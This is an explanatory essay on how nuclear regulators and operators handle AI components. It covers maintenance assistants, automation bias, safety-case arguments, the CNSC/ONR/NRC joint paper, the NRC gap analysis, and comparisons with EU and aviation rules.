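Southern Nuclear, which runs the Hatch plant, already uses AI in maintenance. In June 2025, its staff introduced an assistant that searches the company's records of operating experience. They use it to troubleshoot equipment and prepare work packages, the instructions that technicians take to the job. A second assistant supplies safety procedures to work planners. In *AI at work*, Burkett (2025), who works for the company, reports thousands of uses and better efficiency but gives no error rates.

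Some products come closer to operation. The AI developer Blue Wave makes software that forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling-water reactor will come to its thermal limits, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*. An overly optimistic forecast could lead staff to plan for more power than the fuel can safely produce, although the plant's own measurements should reveal the error. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes PRO-AID, an Argonne National Laboratory tool that diagnoses faults in real time from physics-based models and uses a language model only to explain the results to operators. The language model's mistakes can therefore affect only the explanation, but operators may still act on a wrong explanation.

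The AI tools in general use by late 2026 help with paperwork and maintenance decisions, while people run the reactor using conventional instruments. The maintenance uses matter most for the rule, because a mistake there can go unnoticed in a standby pump for months.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* directly supports asking people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. In its experiment, volunteers in Spain judged the guilt of several defendants with help from a simulated AI that gave wrong assessments. Those who saw the assessment first judged less accurately than those who had to decide first. The method reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since the pathologists had also made their own estimates and still abandoned 38 right answers. Stein would use it only for findings that matter to safety, because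 it means doing the work twice.

It also does little to prevent errors of omission, because a person who receives no warning has nothing to prompt a judgment. A plant could provide that prompt by having operators take a round of readings every few hours before they open the AI's display.

Personal responsibility also helps. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* reviews flight simulations in which people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for the result, and performed better after instructors explained automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Adding a second crew member did not help. This is a problem for nuclear plants, where a colleague's check is a standard precaution. Two people who have read the same AI summary are not independent checks, for much the same reason that two similar programs are not.

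Stein finds that aviation training reduces the bias most when pilots experience deliberate failures of the automation instead of only hearing that it can fail. Some bias remains even then. Stein also recommends that nuclear staff regularly work without AI so that they keep the skill to recognise its mistakes, but this extends the aviation results, and nobody has measured the effect in nuclear crews. Training simulators would be a good place to try deliberate failures, because an instructor could have the AI give crews wrong advice. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are now adding AI to these simulators.

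Operators need conventional instruments in view, because they cannot catch an AI's error without something to compare it with. Having the instruments in view is not always enough, since pilots have followed false alerts that other evidence in the cockpit contradicted. The position of the instruments may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A pressure gauge next to the AI's warning should therefore be more useful than one three screens away, though the experiment did not test gauges.

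Labels may do little to stop people from accepting AI errors. Participants in the same experiment knew that the suggestions came from an AI system and still let errors through, particularly if they thought well of AI. Labels are more useful for tracing errors later. Without them, a technician who opens a work package three months later can't tell that a torque setting came from a paragraph drafted by AI. If the tool turns out to have a fault, the plant can use the labels to find every job that relied on it.

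The case for procedures that never depend on the AI rests on their design, as it does for a one-way data link. Every safety action starts from a conventional alarm or reading, and operators may not delay it because the AI shows nothing wrong. The AI can only give them an extra reason to look. To limit needless demands on safety systems, the procedure can also require a conventional reading to confirm an AI warning before anyone shuts the reactor down because of it. If that stopped nine in ten of the needless shutdowns in the vibration example, the tool would add 0.05 a year instead of 0.5. However, waiting for confirmation may lose some of the early warning the crew bought the tool for, so a milder first response, such as inspecting the pump or lowering the power slightly, often makes more sense.

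People may not follow a written procedure under stress, but a plant can use its simulator to test whether they do. One group of crews would handle an emergency with the AI switched off, and another with the AI giving a false all-clear. If the second group takes a minute longer to start the pumps, the crews depend on the AI regardless of the written procedure.

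## How strictly regulators apply the rule to AI

An operator who wants to install an AI component has to give the regulator a reason to accept it even though it will sometimes fail. In its work for the British regulator ONR, Adelard sets out three claims that a safety case can make:

- The plant can tolerate the failure, because no equipment or person using the wrong output will turn it into a hazard.
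- The failure could cause a hazard, but other equipment or a person prevents it.
- The failure could cause a hazard, but the AI component removes more risk than it adds.

These can be called the tolerance, prevention and trade-off arguments. Adelard expects a real safety case to mix them, for example by preventing some hazards and arguing that the benefits justify the rest.

The tolerance argument satisfies the rule if analysts count a needless trip as a hazard. The clearest example is the use of output limits that make every command harmless. The prevention argument also satisfies the rule if a limiter or monitor acts before the safety systems have to. If the operator relies on the reactor trip to catch the AI component's mistakes, people are still protected, but each mistake places a demand on the safety systems, which the rule forbids.

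The trade-off argument relaxes the rule by allowing an AI component to cause some demands on the safety systems if it prevents more. Suppose a plant has 0.7 demands a year and its safety systems fail once in 10,000 demands. An AI component detects developing faults early enough to prevent 0.3 demands a year, but its own mistakes cause 0.1. Demands fall to 0.5 a year, and the accident frequency falls from 0.00007 to 0.00005 a year. Read strictly, the rule still forbids the 0.1 demands that the component causes, even though the plant is safer with it.

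The same reasoning is much riskier when a failure can block a safety action. If one in 1,000 of the AI-caused demands also disables the protection, that adds 0.0001 accidents a year, bringing the total to 0.00015, about twice the frequency without the AI component. A regulator could reasonably accept a trade-off that adds a few demands and still refuse one that could block safety actions.

How much benefit there is to weigh against the risks of AI depends on the task. Adelard sees the greatest potential where AI does something that neither people nor conventional software could practicably do, such as predicting failures from very large sets of data. But in those cases, the AI's answers are hard to check. Where conventional equipment already does the job, a slight improvement in some conditions is unlikely to justify new ways of failing. Where AI takes over a dangerous job from a person,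 the benefit depends largely on what people have to do after the AI fails.

### A robot in a glove box

In their joint 2024 paper, the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) give the example of work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through gloves fixed into its wall. They suggest that if an AI system did this work instead, the risk of the system damaging the box might be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers would avoid.

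The regulators give no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the comparison. Suppose five workers each receive 2 millisieverts a year from the work, 10 in all. (The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 a year from all sources, mostly natural ones.) A robot would reduce the total to 1, saving 9. But once in 100 years it tears a glove and exposes people to a total of 200 millisieverts, an average of 2 a year. It also jams six times a year, and a technician receives 0.5 millisieverts each time while freeing it, which adds 3. The net saving is 4 millisieverts a year. If the robot jammed 14 times a year, there would be no saving, which is why the regulators advise designers to consider recovery from failures as well as the failures.

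The once-in-100-years figure is the least reliable of these numbers, because nobody can yet calculate how often an AI component will fail. If the robot tore a glove once in 22 years, the tears alone would cancel the saving. Designers could prevent tears by limiting the arm's force, whatever the AI commands. But the safety case would then rest mostly on tolerance of AI failures, with little risk left to trade off. The example is therefore a weak precedent for an AI component that could trip a reactor.

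The operator also has to consider simpler alternatives. If a remotely operated arm without AI would reduce the dose to 1.5 millisieverts a year, adding AI would reduce it by only another 0.5 rather than 9, and one extra jam a year would cancel that benefit.

Even a generous trade-off between lower dose and demands on safety systems needs a limit. When a glove tears, the ventilation must keep drawing air into the glovebox to contain contamination. The operator might accept a robot that occasionally tears a glove in return for the lower dose. A robot that could also block the air outlet would be much harder to accept.

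### The three regulators' grid

The joint paper sorts uses of AI by how much a failure matters and how independently the AI acts.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no direct effect on safety** | Operators may have the most flexibility | People have less time to step in, so the model needs upkeep and controlled changes |
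| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | People can check the output first, but need a robust way of doing so | People may be unable to check in time, so the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must cover for it |

An AI tool that helps design or maintain safety systems belongs in the bottom left, while an algorithm that controls or protects the reactor belongs in the bottom right. The regulators distinguish autonomy from automation, which follows rules written in advance, so a conventional reactor trip is fully automatic but has no autonomy.

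The grid is a poor guide to the rule against creating demands, because the regulators' example of a maintenance tool that leads to reactor trips is in the top half. The regulators do not claim the grid can quantify risk. Before deciding that a failure has little effect, an operator who uses the grid should ask how often that failure could trigger a demand on the safety systems.

The regulators also prefer simple technology because engineers can analyse and understand how it fails. They warn that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system. For an AI adviser in a control room, they would expect the operator to start from the existing standards for control rooms, software and safety classification. The operator would then identify where those standards do not fit the AI and find ways to manage the remaining risk, possibly with conventional equipment.

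The paper is not binding and, according to its disclaimer, represents neither requirements nor guidance from any of the three regulators. Each regulator will make its own assessment, so Britain could reject a design that Canada accepts. An operator can't cite the glove-box example as permission. A design's place in the bottom right of the grid is also not enough reason for a regulator to reject it.

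### The American gap assessment

In June 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began reviewing whether its existing rules were adequate for AI. The report, published in October 2024, covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting them. According to the NRC, the review found the existing framework "generally sufficient", though clarification or guidance might help in some areas.

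The Southwest Research Institute, which did the work, found potential gaps in 71 guides. Nuclear Engineering International describes the eight categories:

| Category | The potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person does something an AI system could do |
| Special computations | Guides say too little about how to judge calculations made with AI |
| Testing before and during start-up | AI systems may need extra tests, including tests of how they fail |
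| Habitability | Guides on keeping control rooms fit for people may need to focus on equipment if nobody works there |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | Guides assume that people do the checks; this category has the most guides |
| Safety software | Existing guides apply to AI but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | Operators' jobs, and so their training, may change |

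The regulations rarely specify who must perform an action or how to make a calculation. Two exceptions are emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (how well metal resists cracking), for which they require physics-based models.

None of the eight categories concerns how often an AI component may cause a demand on the safety systems. This is unsurprising because the researchers looked for places where existing documents conflict with AI or give too little guidance on it. American rules barely limit such demands from any equipment, so there was little text for AI to conflict with. "Generally sufficient" therefore means that the rules can accommodate AI, not that they contain both clauses of the rule.

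The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and AI-based calculations. An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond, and Dennis (2025) reported its conclusions that September in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The group preferred five forms of guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a universal regulatory guide on AI. It was least keen on writing new regulations, revising the old guides one by one, relying on industry standards or changing nothing. It recommended that each technical area choose its own form of guidance, starting where AI will soon affect regulated work, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity.

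### What the NRC has done since

The NRC has made the most visible progress on equipment monitoring. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) describes an approach in which the amount of scrutiny depends on how important the monitored equipment is to safety, what a failure could lead to, how mature the technology is, and whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts. In May 2026, NRC researchers were still developing a way to evaluate machine learning for monitoring passive components.

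The agency has also rehearsed a review, in which Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application and Sandia National Laboratories evaluated it. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the exercise. The application was for software that detects faults in a system for purifying liquid sodium, which some advanced reactors use as coolant. The evaluators first used a checklist to decide whether the application was ready for review. They then asked how accuracy changed with each input, what happened when a faulty sensor was removed, and how the developers chose the threshold for reporting a fault.

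Vilim and colleagues warn that the most accurate model might not produce the safest system. But they leave for future work how to derive the accuracy a model needs from how that accuracy affects the system's safety. Under the rule, this has to be done first. Moderate accuracy may be enough if a missed fault can neither block a safety action nor cause a demand on safety systems. If it can do both, even a very accurate model needs other equipment to back it up. The final report was due in early 2026, but the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page lists a session on a draft in March 2026.

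In December 2026, the NRC still said only that it might update its guidance. Its newer collaboration with France and Germany is about regulators' own use of language software, for instance to classify reports of past events.

Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the agency is also replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Both terms refer to the same technologies, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, so a plant's "SI-enabled" monitoring system may be ordinary machine learning. The new name changes no safety requirement, but anyone searching for the agency's documents now needs to use both terms.

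### What other regimes demand when AI fails

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. An explanatory recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are not necessary for it to function. A nuclear plant cannot run without feedwater control, so an AI feedwater controller may fall outside the category, even though the definition alone seems to cover it and its failure can trip the reactor. An AI leak alarm would fit the category much better.

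The Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It has no equivalent of the American Criterion 24, which requires the protection system to remain adequate after a control component fails. But it sets explicit duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, which the older nuclear rules lack.

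European aviation rules come closer to the nuclear rule and are more exact in one respect. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must not result from any single fault and must be extremely improbable, which the guidance puts at about once in a billion flight hours. The rules also limit lesser failures. One that significantly reduces safety margins or significantly adds to the crew's workload should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and this limit applies even if everyone lands safely.

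Nuclear regulators have no such figure for demands on safety systems and use only the word "excessive". Analysts might assume 0.5 demands a year for a new AI controller, which is about 0.00006 an hour, nearly six times the aviation limit. The comparison is imperfect, because an hour of flight is not equivalent to an hour of reactor operation and a reactor trip might not count as a failure of the severity that limit covers. But it shows that a regulator can set a numerical limit on failures that other protection is expected to catch.

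In a 2024 concept paper on systems that assist people or work alongside them, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency said it expected to restrict machine learning in the two most critical classes of software until the agency had more experience with the methods for checking it.

### Whether nuclear rules are too strict

The UK Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent group appointed by the government, argued in 2025 that complex and risk-averse regulation had helped to make Britain an extremely expensive place to build nuclear plants. It wanted the effort spent on safety to be in proportion to the risk. Its argument was about the whole nuclear sector, but it can be extended to AI components. If the early-warning system in the trade-off example would prevent a net 0.2 demands a year, delaying it by five years for extra paperwork would lead to one demand that the plant could have avoided.

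American companies have made milder requests. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, asked for a flexible framework, and that others wanted sandboxes where companies could work through safety-related uses with the NRC. The international RegLab project has since tried something similar.

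The best reply is that requirements can be proportionate to a risk only if its size is known, and engineers often cannot say how large the risk from an AI component is. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) also raises a political objection. It opposes weakening nuclear regulation to supply power for AI, and warns that doing so could skew cost-benefit analysis and lead to greater tolerance of public exposure to radiation.

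A plant can use AI before this argument is settled. An operator who confines an AI component so that its failures are harmless does not need to estimate how often it fails, and can comply with the rule at modest cost. The dispute matters most for components that are useful only if they have enough freedom that their failures could cause harm.

### Whether AI needs rules of its own

Steve Saunders, in Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, objects that American nuclear plants are adopting AI before the NRC has written rules for it. He counts four reactors using AI in live operation, for tasks such as predicting maintenance needs and monitoring core temperatures. He finds it contradictory that the NRC calls its existing rules sufficient while admitting it has none specifically for AI.

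The two statements are compatible. Criterion 24 applies to any failed control component, whether a relay or a neural network, so it covers AI without a special rule. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes the NRC's Matt Dennis making a similar point when he called the regulations "fairly flexible". Saunders also contrasts the United States with other nuclear countries, but Britain and Canada agreed in the joint paper that existing nuclear standards remain the starting point. The article relies on unnamed experts for its strongest warnings and gives no example of an AI failure at a plant.

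The critics still have a good argument, because a rule can bind an AI component and leave it unclear what would prove compliance. Dennis, of the NRC staff, told the 2025 workshop that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. General rules on separating equipment also do little about AI that affects a plant through the people who use it, such as the maintenance assistants now in American plants.

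### Whether to keep AI out of protection

The case for excluding AI from safety systems is based on reliability. Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, because of the specification and testing problems described earlier. Most trips only need to compare a measurement with a limit, which conventional equipment already does very well. Replacing that equipment with a neural network would add unknown failures and bring little benefit.

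This is a strong argument against letting AI replace a trip channel, but a weaker one against letting it request additional trips. Suppose conventional protection misses one in 10,000 of the plant's 0.7 demands a year, and an AI component that can only add trip requests catches half of those misses. The component would prevent 0.000035 accidents a year. If the plant fails to remove the heat after one shutdown in 100,000, the component could cause up to 3.5 false trips a year before it did more harm than good. Adelard also sees earlier fault detection as a possible benefit, but warns that extra false trips may cancel it.

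It is hard to prove that the component catches half of the misses. Those misses happen about once in 14,000 years, so the plant's records will never provide the evidence, and simulations help only if they include the conditions that defeat the conventional channels. A cautious regulator would give the AI component no credit. The safety analysis would then include its false trips but none of its benefits, so the operator would have no reason to install it.

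CNSC, ONR and NRC leave open how strictly the rule applies to AI. They consider AI very hard to justify where a failure would have severe consequences, but expect that engineers may in time develop ways to verify it. Until then, an operator could connect an AI component to a recorder instead of the trip logic and count its false alarms without triggering demands on safety systems.
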